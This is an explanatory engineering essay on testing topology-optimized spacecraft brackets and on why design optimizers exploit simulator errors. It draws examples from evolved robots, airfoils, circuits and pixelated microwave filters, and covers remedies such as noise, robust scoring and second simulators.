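### Stress peaks and repeated loads

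Compliance is a total for the whole part, so a very high stress in one small corner hardly affects it, even though the metal can bend permanently or crack there. The optimizer's coarse model may also miss this stress. Goddard's guide therefore requires a more detailed finite element analysis before anyone makes the part. In areas of high stress, the engineer keeps shrinking the elements until doing so changes the result by less than about 5 or 10 per cent.

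The engineer then calculates a margin of safety:

margin = allowable stress / (calculated stress × safety factor) − 1

A positive margin passes. The usual safety factor at Goddard is 1.25 against permanent bending and 1.4 against breaking.

Even this check involves judgement. In one of the guide's examples, the calculated stress is 232.5 megapascals at the edge of a bolt hole but 83 megapascals one element away. If the aluminium can take 240 megapascals before it bends permanently, the first figure gives a margin of −0.17 and the second gives 1.31. McClelland considers it generally acceptable to use the lower stress, because the model treats the bolted connection as perfectly rigid and so overestimates the peak. That seems reasonable for a single heavy load, but real bolt holes also concentrate stress, and the distance covered by "one element" depends on the element size.

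Repeated loads can also cause fatigue, in which a crack grows even though each load is much too small to break the part. Many steels have an endurance limit, a stress below which they can survive any number of repetitions. According to NASA's *Guidance on Strength, Fatigue, and Fracture Control Requirements* (2024), engineers do not currently assume that 3D-printed metals have such a limit. They can only set a stress at which failure is unlikely within a given number of repetitions, which is 10 million or more in the guidance. A part vibrating at 150 hertz reaches 10 million in less than 19 hours. The compliance formula does not account for repetitions, so fatigue needs its own analysis and test data.

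### A NASA bracket tested to failure

One of McClelland's brackets went through vibration and strength tests. It was for EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope that studies planets around other stars, and it had to hold a 1.35-kilogram mirror assembly. The bracket had to withstand 10 times the force of gravity vertically and 3 times sideways when the parachute opened. Its target mass was 0.2 kilograms. Its first natural frequency, the lowest at which it readily vibrates, had to be above 100 hertz so that the telescope's cooler would not set it shaking.

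Two engineers spent two days on a series of four conventional designs. The software then produced two designs in about an hour, one for machining and one for printing. The figures in this table are calculated.

| Design | Mass (kg) | First natural frequency (Hz) | Highest stress (MPa) | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, first | 0.59 | 137 | 26.3 | Machinable |
| Human, second | 0.18 | 37 | 189 | Difficult, no supplier quoted a price |
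| Human, third | 0.27 | 65 | 103 | Difficult, no supplier quoted a price |
| Human, fourth | 0.18 | 108 | 60.7 | Neither machinable nor printable |
| Generated, for machining | 0.20 | 147 | 14.8 | $1,000 and 3 days |
| Generated, for printing | 0.20 | 177 | 11.2 | $2,000 and 3 weeks |

McClelland compares the generated designs with the third human one. Natural frequency rises only with the square root of stiffness, so the generated design for machining was roughly five times as stiff as that design, and also lighter. But the comparison is somewhat biased in the software's favour, because the fourth human design met the numerical requirements and the engineers might have found a version that a workshop could make if they had continued. McClelland also did the structural analysis for the human designs while developing the rival method.

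The physical tests are better evidence. McClelland (2022), in an earlier paper also called *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, reports that Goddard obtained four versions of the bracket, apparently a single copy of each. Two were machined from aluminium, and the other two were printed from a single design in different aluminium alloys. Three of the four were vibration-tested, and their first natural frequencies were within 3 per cent of the predictions. The model predicted stiffness well, even for such unusual shapes.

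The model predicted strength much less accurately. The brackets generally failed at more than three times the predicted load. McClelland thinks this is because the prediction used the highest stress at any point in the model. In an optimized part, these peaks usually occur only in small areas near the bolts, and the surrounding metal carries much less stress.

A part that is too strong is better than one that is too weak, but the model also predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the machined one, when the machined one was significantly stronger. Because the shapes differed, we can't tell from this result alone whether the shape or the printing was responsible. The two printed brackets had the same shape, so comparing them is more informative. One alloy should have been clearly stronger than the other but was only slightly stronger.

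McClelland suggests that the data for the printed metals were less accurate. They came from manufacturers' data sheets, and a printed metal's strength can depend on the machine and settings. Engineers have much better data for ordinary machined aluminium. His explanation fits the results, but with so few brackets, some of the difference could be due to chance.

Goddard found similar agreement on vibration in tests of other generated parts, which also survived their required loads. Printing was critically better than machining in only one of the 2022 paper's applications, a titanium mount about 60 centimetres long that would have been too expensive to cut from a solid block. Engineers can therefore often machine an optimized shape and avoid the problems of printed metal.

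McClelland concludes that these structures add no risk to a project and may reduce it. His tests support this for small metal parts with well-known loads. He also wants to use the method for trusses more than a metre long, where Ferrari and Sigmund's warnings about buckling would matter more.

### Printed brackets for satellites and jet engines

The satellite bracket that qualified in 2022 was 25 per cent lighter than its predecessor. Its makers printed it by selective laser melting, in which a laser melts metal powder one thin layer at a time. They then heated the brackets to make the metal's internal structure more uniform, and after the load tests they examined the metal and measured the brackets' dimensions. According to *Design optimization and validation for additive manufacturing*, the company kept its finite element model and the qualification levels confidential, so outsiders know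 that the bracket passed but not how severe the tests were.

A German project compared an optimized bracket with one already in orbit, a machined part that holds a star tracker on the University of Stuttgart's Flying Laptop satellite. A star tracker is a camera that works out the satellite's orientation from the stars. Huembert, Dügmeci and colleagues printed three copies of the optimized bracket and compared their natural frequency and distortion with the calculations (*Topology Optimization of a Star Tracker Camera Bracket*, 2019). The new design was 30 per cent lighter, and its first natural frequency was 43 per cent higher. A part that has flown is a more convincing baseline than one from a two-day design exercise, although its designers may not have tried to make it as light as possible.

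*Topology Optimization for Additive Manufacturing* (2018) describes another optimized star tracker bracket and a smaller insert, both flown on a satellite built by Surrey Satellite Technology. The team added a safety factor of 1.5 to the usual ones because printed parts had little flight history. It also printed ten bars alongside the parts for strength tests, scanned every component for internal flaws and ran vibration tests. The parts were working in orbit in 2018, which mainly shows that they survived the launch, when a bracket bears most of its heavy loads.

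In 2020, a European group, Willner, Lender and colleagues, described an optimized part as "near flight qualified" in *Potential and challenges of additive manufacturing for topology optimized spacecraft structures*. They had revised the design using measurements of the powder, the metal and the printing process, then put the part through temperature cycles, vibration, steady loads and inspection.

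These are mostly published successes, and a team whose bracket broke in a qualification test would have less reason to write about it. Some of the reported difficulties come from printing, and a machined part of the same shape would not have them. The 2018 team found that downward-facing surfaces tend to be rougher because they form against loose powder, so it kept heavily loaded areas away from them. Steep overhangs need temporary supports that someone then has to remove, and uneven cooling can warp the part.

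Pores are harder to deal with because they can be inside the metal. The 2018 team's aluminium was at least 99.7 per cent dense, but an average doesn't show where the remaining pores are. One just below a highly stressed surface can do much more harm than one in the middle of a thick member. In *Fatigue analysis and non-destructive evaluation of loaded aluminum brackets*, Senck, Reiter and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in optimized jet-engine brackets. They scanned the brackets before and after repeated loading with X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-rays, and compared the fatigue tests with simulations. They conclude that scans and simulations together can help to predict where a bracket is likely to fail, but it is harder to predict how long it will last.

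The optimized shape can also cause trouble during machining. One of Goddard's parts had four separate mounting pads, which made it stiffer for its weight than a version with connected pads. But the separate pads bent away from the cutting tool, because the optimization had included the loads in service but not the force of the cutter. Connecting the pads would have made the part easier to machine but slightly heavier.

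### How much people redraw

Engineers changed the optimizer's output to different extents in all of these projects. The makers of the 2022 bracket redrew the output themselves, while Huembert and colleagues converted theirs into ordinary design geometry to judge whether it could be manufactured. The optimization software in the 2018 project did not account for overhangs, trapped powder or heat, so engineers revised the shapes by hand and analysed them again.

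Goddard's software includes some manufacturing limits, but its users still edit the results, removing stray surfaces and turning lumpy struts into smooth cylinders. They may also have to try several target masses before the design "looks good". In NASA's *Generative Design*, McClelland says that people need to check the algorithm's designs because it sometimes makes structures too thin.

The load tests therefore covered optimized shapes that engineers had corrected, and they don't show how often an unedited result would pass. This matters mainly to anyone who wants to remove the engineer from the process. Someone who only wants a good bracket can have an engineer edit the result, which takes much less time than designing one from nothing.

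### Qualifying parts with hidden flaws

NASA's 2024 guidance applies to almost any kind of printed part, whether or not an optimizer designed it. It explains how to satisfy NASA's binding standards, and assumes that the printing process already meets the agency's requirements and that strength and fatigue data are available. Its advice on controlling cracks is mainly for crewed spacecraft, though other projects can use it.

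The guidance distinguishes qualification tests, which check a design, from proof tests, which check the actual part that will fly. Qualification tests use flight-quality hardware. If the test specimen will never fly, engineers can apply the highest load the design must withstand without breaking. If it may fly, they keep the load below the level that would permanently bend it. A proof test can reveal a badly printed part even when the design is sound.

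Printed parts need individual attention because their flaws can vary from one print to the next. The laser may fail to melt some of the powder, leaving a hard-to-detect cavity deep inside the part. Gas trapped in the metal or too much laser energy can also leave round pores.

Inspection can't find every flaw, so engineers use an approach called damage tolerance. They assume the part contains a crack that inspection could have missed. Then they show, by analysis or testing, that the crack would not grow enough to cause failure during the part's service life multiplied by a safety factor. A standard measure of what an inspection can find is the flaw size it detects at least 90 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence.

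The basic formula for cracks is:

K = Yσ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress, a is the crack's length and Y depends on the crack's shape and position. The part breaks when K reaches the material's fracture toughness. If the stress doubles, the longest crack the part can tolerate is a quarter as long. Removing material until the stress is just within the limit therefore leaves a part that can tolerate only small cracks. Goddard's lightly stressed brackets should tolerate much larger ones.

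The same formula shows how a proof test can screen for cracks. If a part survives 1.2 times its highest service load, any crack in it must be shorter than 1/1.2², or about 70 per cent, of the length that would break it in service. Engineers must then estimate how many repeated loads it would take for a crack to grow from there to the breaking length. A higher proof load rules out smaller cracks, but it can also damage a good part.

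One passed test gives little information about other copies of the same part. If engineers know only that one copy passed, they can be 95 per cent confident that at least 5 per cent of copies would pass. After three passes out of three, they can be equally confident that at least 37 per cent would pass. They would need 29 straight passes to reach 90 per cent, and 299 to reach 99 per cent. The strength values that NASA calls B-basis and A-basis use the 90 and 99 per cent levels respectively, also with 95 per cent confidence.

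Instead of testing 299 brackets, engineers can test many small samples of the metal and combine the results with structural analysis. They can also load a bracket until it fails, which is more informative than a pass because it shows how much strength the bracket had beyond the required load. But a test with a single steady load in one direction can't show how the bracket would respond to a load from another direction, a different temperature or millions of vibrations.

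If a printed part can't meet NASA's requirements for controlling cracks, the guidance suggests better inspection, more testing, a redesign or a different material, and adds that printing may not be acceptable for that part. Many optimized parts can avoid the problem because they can be machined instead. Goddard's guide recommends machining for most applications, since a machined part in one of the centre's usual metals is the easiest and cheapest to qualify for flight.

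## Why do optimizers find the faults in a simulator, and what prevents it?

Early topology optimization programs produced checkerboard patterns because the calculation overstated their stiffness. Any simulator can mislead a search in this way if it overrates some designs more than others. This can happen even when the errors don't favour any particular kind of design, because picking the best score favours designs whose scores are too high.

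### The best score is usually too high

Suppose a program scores n equally good designs and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the design's true performance plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, so a typical score is off by about s. Since the designs are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest error, M.

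A short calculation limits the expected size of M. For any positive number k, e^(kM) is one term in the sum of e^(k × error) over all n designs. All the terms are positive, so it can't be larger than the sum. With normal errors, each term has an expected value of e^(k²s²/2), so the expected value of e^(kM) is at most n e^(k²s²/2). The exponential curve bends upwards, which means that e raised to the expected value of kM can't exceed the expected value of e^(kM). Taking logarithms and dividing by k gives:

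expected M ≤ (ln n)/k + ks²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when k = √(2 ln n)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln n). The actual expected values are a little below this limit.

| Designs scored | Limit, s√(2 ln n) | Winner's expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1s | 1.5s |
| 100 | 3.0s | 2.5s |
| 10,000 | 4.3s | 3.9s |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3s | 4.9s |

Real candidates vary in quality. If the simulator's errors and the candidates' true performance are both normally distributed, with standard deviations s and t, then the fraction of the winner's apparent advantage that comes from error is s²/(s² + t²). When s equals t, error accounts for half of the advantage. The winner of a million is still far better than an average design, so the search was worth doing, but the winner's score is a poor forecast of its true performance. When s is a tenth of t, error accounts for only about 1 per cent of the advantage.

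A simulator's errors on different designs are seldom independent. If it overrates every design by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. If the errors of any two designs have a correlation of r, the winner's expected error is √(1 − r) times what it would be with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Similar designs also tend to share errors, so a million near-copies may be equivalent to only a few hundred independent designs.

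Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one design in 100,000 triggers a bug that adds 50s to its score. The bug raises the overall standard deviation by only about 1 per cent, and an engineer who checked the simulator on a hundred designs would almost certainly miss it. But a million random designs would include about ten that trigger it, and one of those would almost certainly win. The winner's score would be too high by more than 50s instead of 4.9s.

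A directed search can do even worse than random sampling because it builds on the errors it has already found. Suppose 100 bits describe a design but don't affect its true performance. Because of faults in the simulator, each bit adds 0.1s to the score at one value and subtracts 0.1s at the other. The errors of random designs have a standard deviation of s, as before, and the highest-scoring of a million has an error of about 4.9s. A program that flips one bit at a time and keeps each change that raises the score reaches the largest possible error, 10s, after scoring 101 designs.

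In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) measured how much simulated and real scores can differ. They used a four-legged robot whose gait depended on just two numbers, so they could map nearly every possible gait. They tried 5,500 gaits in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot, scoring each by the distance covered in ten seconds. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one, and their high-scoring areas overlapped only in a small region.

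In searches run only in simulation, the best gait covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in the simulator but only 411 on the robot. The real distances also varied widely between runs. The simulator predicted foot slip poorly, and small errors grow quickly in an unstable gait. Mouret and colleagues point out that most engineers know roughly where their simulation tools go wrong and avoid relying on those parts. An optimizer lacks this knowledge unless someone supplies it.

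### Faulty arithmetic, missing physics and missing requirements

A simulator can contain the right laws of physics and still calculate their effects inaccurately. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. Lehman and colleagues recount that some of his swimmers reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each small time step. The errors are small for slow movements, but in fast ones they add up and can create energy from nothing.

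A simulated weight on a spring shows why twitching helps. The Euler method multiplies its energy by 1 + ω²h² at every step, where h is the step length in seconds and ω is the oscillation rate in radians per second. If h is 0.01, a weight oscillating at ω = 2 gains 0.04 per cent a step, while one at ω = 50 gains 25 per cent. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but they also gained energy by moving fast.

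Nick Cheney and others found another numerical fault when they evolved soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly. The researchers had to add damping, raise the robots' minimum size and change how the simulator chose its time step.

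In other cases, the model leaves out some of the physics. William Punch worked with physicists to search for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow balls called buckyballs. The physicists had a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, but the search put every atom at the same point in space. They had presumably tested the model only on arrangements with the atoms apart. After the physicists corrected the model, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

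The score can also leave out a requirement even if the simulation is accurate, as happened with the evolved lens more than 20 metres thick. It happened again when Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the arrangement of underground rocks from the echoes of controlled explosions. The evolved layouts did very well on a standard geological score based on how the waves line up. But they were chaotic piles of angular blocks, and an expert said that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" could accept them. Different arrangements of rock can produce similar echoes, so geologists also rely on knowledge of how rock forms, which the score didn't include.

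Correcting the score can create a new loophole. Petr Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump, and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers and stood still. He then scored them on the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures' scores rose nearly tenfold, but these were long poles with a heavy head. They fell over head first and swung their feet into the air.

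These anecdotes show what can happen but not how often it does. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories, received 90 submissions and published a selection they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the searches in which nothing odd happened, so their view that flawed scores are probably the most common cause of surprise is an informed impression. The collection is also likely to over-represent spectacular failures. An error that makes a bracket look 5 per cent stiffer than it is would be harder to notice and less interesting to report.

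### Airfoils with one, two and six bumps

Even the person who knows a design best can find it hard to see that a requirement is missing. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) tried to improve an airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) that he had designed for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. He wanted the least drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25. The lift coefficient measures how much lift a wing produces for its size and speed.

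At first he fixed only the lift, and the program began to produce a very thin airfoil that nobody could build. Over several attempts, he also fixed the thickness at two places, the angles of the front and rear edges, and the force that tends to twist the wing. With these limits and 40 remaining ways to vary the shape, the program reduced the drag by 13 per cent.

The improvement disappeared at other lift coefficients. On a slow wing like this one, air tends to separate from the surface and reattach further back, leaving a bubble of stagnant air that adds drag. The program had added a small bump that filled the bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump and formed a bigger bubble. At higher lift, the flow became turbulent too early, and the wing soon stalled. As Drela gave the program more freedom, the useful range of lift coefficients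 narrowed until it almost vanished.

Drela then asked for low drag at two lift coefficients and got an airfoil with two bumps, which was still worse in practice than his original. When he specified six lift coefficients, the airfoil had six bumps. This version seemed slightly better than the original over the lower part of the range, but it would have been hard to build with the methods used for such light aircraft. Drela didn't blame the optimizer, which had correctly solved the problem he gave it. He thought even the most experienced aerodynamicist couldn't have foreseen the six bumps.

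An airfoil for much faster flight behaved similarly. The program reduced its drag by 37 per cent at Mach 0.74, or 74 per cent of the speed of sound, but its drag at lower speeds rose considerably. Optimizing for four speeds seemed to produce a real improvement, though there was still a small bump for each speed. All these results are calculated, so they don't show how the new airfoils would have performed in a wind tunnel.

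Drela concluded that the number of flight conditions has to grow in proportion to the number of variables the program can use to change the shape. Each condition needs its own simulation, and his searches typically took several times as many steps as there were variables, so doubling the variables would roughly quadruple the total number of simulations. Limiting the variables, or how sharply the surface can curve, takes less computation but may exclude the best airfoil.

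### Circuits that work in only one place

Circuits are good for testing whether the fault lies in the simulator, because a programmable chip can run the same design in moments. In *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory evolved an AND gate, whose output should be high only when both of its inputs are. They used a chip on which a program can connect individual transistors. Each run bred 30 circuits for 30 generations.

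Stoica and colleagues ran the search about 20 times in simulation and about 20 times on the chip. Of two top circuits from simulation, the lower-scoring one also worked on the chip, but the higher-scoring one did not. A circuit that evolved and worked on the chip failed in simulation. The researchers present these as examples and don't report how many runs had the same problem.

When a simulation and a physical test disagreed, the simulator wasn't always at fault. A candidate on a chip can leave behind electric charge that affects the next one, so a circuit can do well in a rapid series of tests but fail when tested alone. The measuring equipment can also produce misleading scores. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes circuits evolved on real chips to oscillate at chosen frequencies. They scored well by oscillating at a multiple of the target, which the equipment couldn't distinguish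 from the target because of aliasing. For example, if a device takes 1,000 readings a second, a signal at 1,100 hertz gives the same readings as one at 100 hertz.

A later paper by Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* (2004), describes circuits that failed because the tests were too narrow. An evolved OR gate gave the right output for all four combinations of its two inputs, but only when they came in the order the search had used. After other changes of input, it responded very slowly. One NAND gate worked when its inputs changed every few microseconds but gave wrong answers when they stayed the same for seconds. Other gates couldn't drive copies of themselves, which would make them useless in a larger circuit.

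Engineers don't normally list these requirements, because ordinary gates already meet them, but Stoica and colleagues added them to the search. They tested every input change that should alter the output, and made the tests long enough to expose circuits that worked only briefly. They also let inputs connect only to the transistors' control terminals, which draw almost no current. With this rule, the search found gates that could drive one another almost ten times as fast.

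The team then manufactured one of the circuits, which acts as a NAND gate at one supply voltage and a NOR gate at another. Its behaviour matched the simulation very well. It also passed tests from −20 to 200 °C and with the supply voltage 10 per cent too high or too low, although the search had used only the normal temperature and voltages. This was a single small circuit, but it shows that an evolved layout of transistors can behave as predicted if the tests are thorough enough.

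### Adding noise and scoring the worst case

The easiest way to make a search less likely to rely on a doubtful detail of the simulator is to vary that detail at random. For example, the program can change the floor's friction in every trial. A simulated robot that walks well only at one exact level of friction then does badly in most trials and loses to one that depends less on friction. Jakobi and colleagues found with their wheeled robot that the random variation should be realistic.

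Jakobi later proposed hiding every unreliable part of a simulator in an "envelope of noise", and used this method to evolve a controller for a six-legged robot. According to Mouret and colleagues, he gave no general procedure for deciding what to vary or by how much, so the method often takes many experiments. They consider it especially hard to apply to walking. Noise also makes the scores less reliable. Averaging several trials reduces the random error, but halving it takes four times as many trials.

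*Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) describes how researchers used noise to filter designs for robots made of living tissue. They added noise to the simulated robots' control systems and kept the designs that still behaved as intended. They then built and measured some of these, and used how they differed from the simulation to constrain later designs.

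Robust optimization makes this approach more systematic. The program scores several versions of each candidate, for example with slightly different dimensions, materials or temperatures. It can then use the average score, as Horrocks and Khalifa did in 1996 to allow for manufacturing variations in circuits, or the worst score, as the ST5 team did with imperfectly bent wires.

Ranking designs by their average score can pick a different winner than ranking them by their worst score. Suppose design A scores 10, 10, 10 and 2 in four versions, while design B scores 7, 7, 7 and 6. A has the higher average, 8 against 6.75, but B has the higher worst score, 6 against 2. The average makes sense when a factory can test its products and discard the bad ones. For a satellite part that nobody can replace, the worst score is usually the better guide.

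Scoring four versions takes about four times as much computing, and the four may not include the worst case. The method also doesn't help with a fault that affects every version equally. A model that lets atoms overlap will do so at any temperature, because varying a model's numbers can't add a force it leaves out.

### Mixing simulated and real trials

Hardware tests can reveal physics that a simulator leaves out, even when no one knows what is missing. Stoica and colleagues tried two ways of combining these tests with simulation. In one, the program tested every circuit both in the simulator and on the chip, then averaged the two scores. In the other, it tested each circuit in only one of the two, chosen at random with equal probability.

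The random version works with only one test per circuit. A circuit that depends on a quirk of the chip may do well once and have descendants, but the program will probably soon test those in the simulator, where they fail. The chance that a single line of descent goes five generations without a simulator test is only about 3 per cent.

The team ran each version five times. In every run, the best six circuits of the last generation behaved similarly in simulation and on the chip. Circuits from the same run are often close relatives, so this is weaker evidence than 60 separate successes would be, but the contrast with circuits evolved only in simulation or only on the chip is clear. The team also began to reward circuits for working on the chip and failing in the simulator, and the first results did both, so selection can widen the gap between simulator and chip as well as close it.

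This method rejects designs that use real effects missing from the simulator. Thompson's tone discriminator would have failed, because no simulation of it ever worked. But engineers can use software to analyse the circuits that pass, including under conditions nobody has tested. For most practical purposes that seems worthwhile, though it rules out some of the unusual designs that made evolution on hardware attractive.

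Stoica and colleagues report that Thompson later carried out his own proposal, scoring each candidate on several chips and at different temperatures. Thompson's original run took two to three weeks, and using five chips one after another would have taken ten to fifteen. Testing them at the same time would avoid most of the delay but require five sets of equipment.

In 2000, Stoica and colleagues objected that a circuit that works on several chips may still fail on a new one. Using more chips makes success on a new one more likely, but the chips used during the search are biased evidence, because the program has already rejected every circuit that failed on them. Engineers still need to test the final circuit on chips that the search never used.

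### Predicting where the simulator is wrong

Real trials are often too slow or too hard on the equipment to use for every candidate. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) notes that an evolutionary algorithm can need hundreds of thousands of tests. Mouret and colleagues managed with about ten real tests by using them only to learn where the simulator was reliable. They call this the transferability approach and tried it on the same four-legged robot.

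The search used a population of 40 gaits and ran for 200 generations in the simulator. Every 20 generations, the program picked the gait that differed most from the others and ran it on the real robot. It compared the robot's path with the simulated one to measure the mismatch. For gaits it hadn't tried on the robot, it estimated the mismatch from the distance the simulated robot covered, the average height of its centre and its final heading.

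The estimate was a weighted average of the measured mismatches, with similar gaits counting more. Suppose the weight falls with the square of the difference between two gaits. If one tested gait has a mismatch of 10 and differs from the new gait by 1 unit, and another has a mismatch of 100 and differs by 3 units, the estimate is:

(10/1² + 100/3²) / (1/1² + 1/3²) = 19

The search then looked for gaits that covered a long distance in simulation and had a low estimated mismatch. These goals often conflict, so it kept a range of compromises instead of a single best gait. At the end, the program chose the gait that went farthest in simulation among those whose estimated reliability was above a limit set by the user.

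The chosen gaits covered nearly the same distance in reality as in simulation. The real robot also walked further with them than with gaits from any other method the team tried. One of those methods searched directly on the robot with 20 tests. Another took the best gait from simulation and made ten further adjustment steps on the robot, which helped but still gave much worse results than the chosen gaits.

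The method didn't find the best gait. The gaits it chose covered less than the 1,500 millimetres or so that both the simulated and the real robot could cover. A fast gait that the simulator predicts badly gets a poor reliability estimate even if it would work in reality. The test was also fairly easy, with only two numbers to adjust and many good gaits. With hundreds of variables, ten trials would leave most possible gaits far from anything the robot had tried.

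The team also tested surrogate models, statistical models that learn to predict a design's score from earlier results, in this case trials on the real robot. The surrogate models did better than searching in simulation alone, but not significantly better than searching directly on the robot.

Surrogates are usually much faster than a detailed simulation, but they can be very wrong about designs unlike the ones they learned from. Suppose the true score of a design is x(10 − x), where x is a dimension between 0 and 10. An engineer tests x at 1, 2 and 3, gets scores of 9, 16 and 21, and fits a straight line to them. The line is within 0.7 of the true score at each tested point. But it keeps rising, so a search for the highest prediction chooses x = 10, where the line predicts a score of about 63 and the true score is 0.

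Checking the surrogate's accuracy on more designs between 1 and 3 wouldn't reveal the problem. The engineer could restrict the search to that range, which is safe but misses the true best value of 5. It is better to test the design the search picks and then fit a new model, because each failure adds data where the search went wrong. A model that estimates its own uncertainty can help the search avoid untested regions, if the estimate is reasonable there.

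Mouret and colleagues argue that learning where a simulator fails is usually easier than learning to predict a design's score. A model that predicts how far a robot will walk has to capture much of the physics of walking, which it can't learn from a few trials. But a simple rule can sometimes identify bad simulations. For instance, many simulators make robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, so a limit on height would exclude those gaits. The argument is persuasive when a good simulator already exists and fails in recognizable ways.

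### Checking with a second simulator

A second simulator can catch some of the first one's errors without a hardware test. The program picks a winner partly because the first simulator overrated it. A second simulator with unrelated errors is as likely to underrate that design as to overrate it, so its score is a fair estimate. But if the errors of two equally accurate simulators have a correlation of 0.8, the second will repeat about 80 per cent of the first one's error, and an overestimate of 4.9s would shrink only to 3.9s.

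In *Bridging the Reality Gap*, Eaton (2016) used this method to teach the Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot, to kick a ball. The search ran in the V-REP simulator and scored each kick by multiplying the time the robot stayed upright, up to five seconds, by one plus the distance the ball travelled forward. Kicks that scored well in V-REP then had to work in Webots, a simulator with different physics software, before Eaton tried them on the robot.

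To check the method, he took the best kick from each of ten generations in one run and tried all ten in Webots and on the robot.

| Result in Webots | Kicks | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5 | 4 stable, 1 not |
| Partly unstable | 3 | 1 effective but unsteady, 2 unstable |
| Consistently unstable | 2 | Both unstable |

Four of the ten kicks were fully successful on the robot, and all four were among the five that had passed in Webots. Screening with this second simulator therefore raised the success rate from four in ten to four in five without rejecting a good kick. But with only five kicks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 per cent to nearly 100. The kicks also came from a single run, and Eaton played them more slowly on the real robot to protect it, which made them more likely to work.

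This added little work because Webots had to test only the finalists. The main weakness is that two simulators may share an error. Eaton used similar models of the robot in both, and he suspected that both had the wrong floor friction because the real robot wobbled slightly as it came to rest after one of the kicks. The group that evolved an antenna for TDRS-C also used a second simulator, but then built the antenna and measured it, which would have revealed errors shared by the two simulators.

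### When the simulation is right and the problem is wrong

None of these methods reliably finds a missing requirement. A second simulator would give the 20-metre lens the same good score, and if someone could build the lens, it might perform as predicted. Drela's bumps could pass a wind-tunnel test at the one lift coefficient he had specified. Someone has to look at the result and notice which requirement is missing from the score.

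Drela's program let him change the goals and limits between optimization steps. It also showed the predicted effect of each change at all the flight conditions he was considering, so he could often foresee problems and stop. He concluded that optimization still involves trial and error, but the designer revises the problem statement instead of the shape. He found optimization most useful when he could no longer rely on intuition, because it quickly gave him new directions to try.

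## Do machine-designed radio chips and optical instruments work when built?

A search can exploit errors in its simulator, so it is less likely to go wrong when the simulator is accurate. Simulators of radio waves and light are among the best, because Maxwell's equations describe both very accurately and a computer can solve them for almost any arrangement of metal or glass. The ST5 team relied on this accuracy when it evolved its bent-wire antennas. Other engineers have used the same approach to design flat parts that guide radio waves across a circuit board or light across a chip. They call it inverse design, because they specify the behaviour they want and a program finds a geometry that produces it.

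Machine-designed radio parts have generally worked when built. A well-known optical part also worked, but it lost more light than its designers intended. The most ambitious designs are for gravitational-wave detectors, and their predicted gains come only from simulation.

### A filter made of pixels

Engineers usually design a microwave filter by starting with a known arrangement of metal strips and adjusting their lengths and widths. *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (Zhou, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to design a filter, which had to pass low frequencies and block high ones. A program decided which squares, or pixels, of a 13-by-13 grid on a small patch of circuit board to cover with metal. The grid allows 2^169 patterns, about 7 × 10^50.

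Engineers describe such a part by its scattering parameters, or S-parameters. These give the strength and timing of the waves that come out of each connection, or port, when a wave goes into one of them. The filter needs three at each frequency, for the wave reflected at the input, the wave reflected at the output and the wave that gets through.

Simulating each pattern in full is slow. Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026), in *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner*, needed about 24 seconds per pattern on a slightly larger grid. Even with four simulations running at once, searching 100,000 patterns would take about a week. Both projects therefore trained a neural network as a surrogate model to predict the simulator's results.

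For the filter, the team simulated 100,000 random patterns, then rotated and mirrored them to make 400,000 examples. The network takes a pattern and outputs 114 numbers, two for each of the three S-parameters at each of 19 frequencies from 1 to 10 gigahertz. Training took eight hours on one graphics card. A genetic algorithm then bred patterns and used the network to find those whose predicted response was closest to the target.

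On examples kept out of training, the network's average error was 3.2 per cent. This doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction for the winning pattern, because the search favours patterns whose performance the network overestimates. The 3.2 per cent figure may also be slightly too low. If the team set the test examples aside after the rotations, some of them were rotated copies of training patterns.

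The finished filter nevertheless worked. Up to 7 gigahertz it loses less than 0.36 decibels, or about 8 per cent of the power, and beyond 9.5 gigahertz it lets through less than 1 per cent. The measured response agrees closely with the simulated one. But Zhou and colleagues don't compare their filter with a conventional one of the same size, so the result doesn't show whether a pixelated filter is better.

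To investigate how the filter works, the researchers also moved a tiny crystal on the end of a glass fibre across it in steps of half a pixel. An electric field changes how the crystal affects light, so they could measure the field's strength at each point from the light returning along the fibre.

At frequencies the filter passes, the scans showed a continuous metal path from input to output. A one-pixel gap surrounded the path, with scattered metal pixels beyond it. The field around the path resembled that of an ordinary transmission line, a strip of metal that carries a signal. Some of the path's pixels meet only at their corners. The designers had made each metal pixel 10 per cent too large so that diagonal neighbours would touch, unlike in topology optimization, where contact at corners gave checkerboards a false stiffness.

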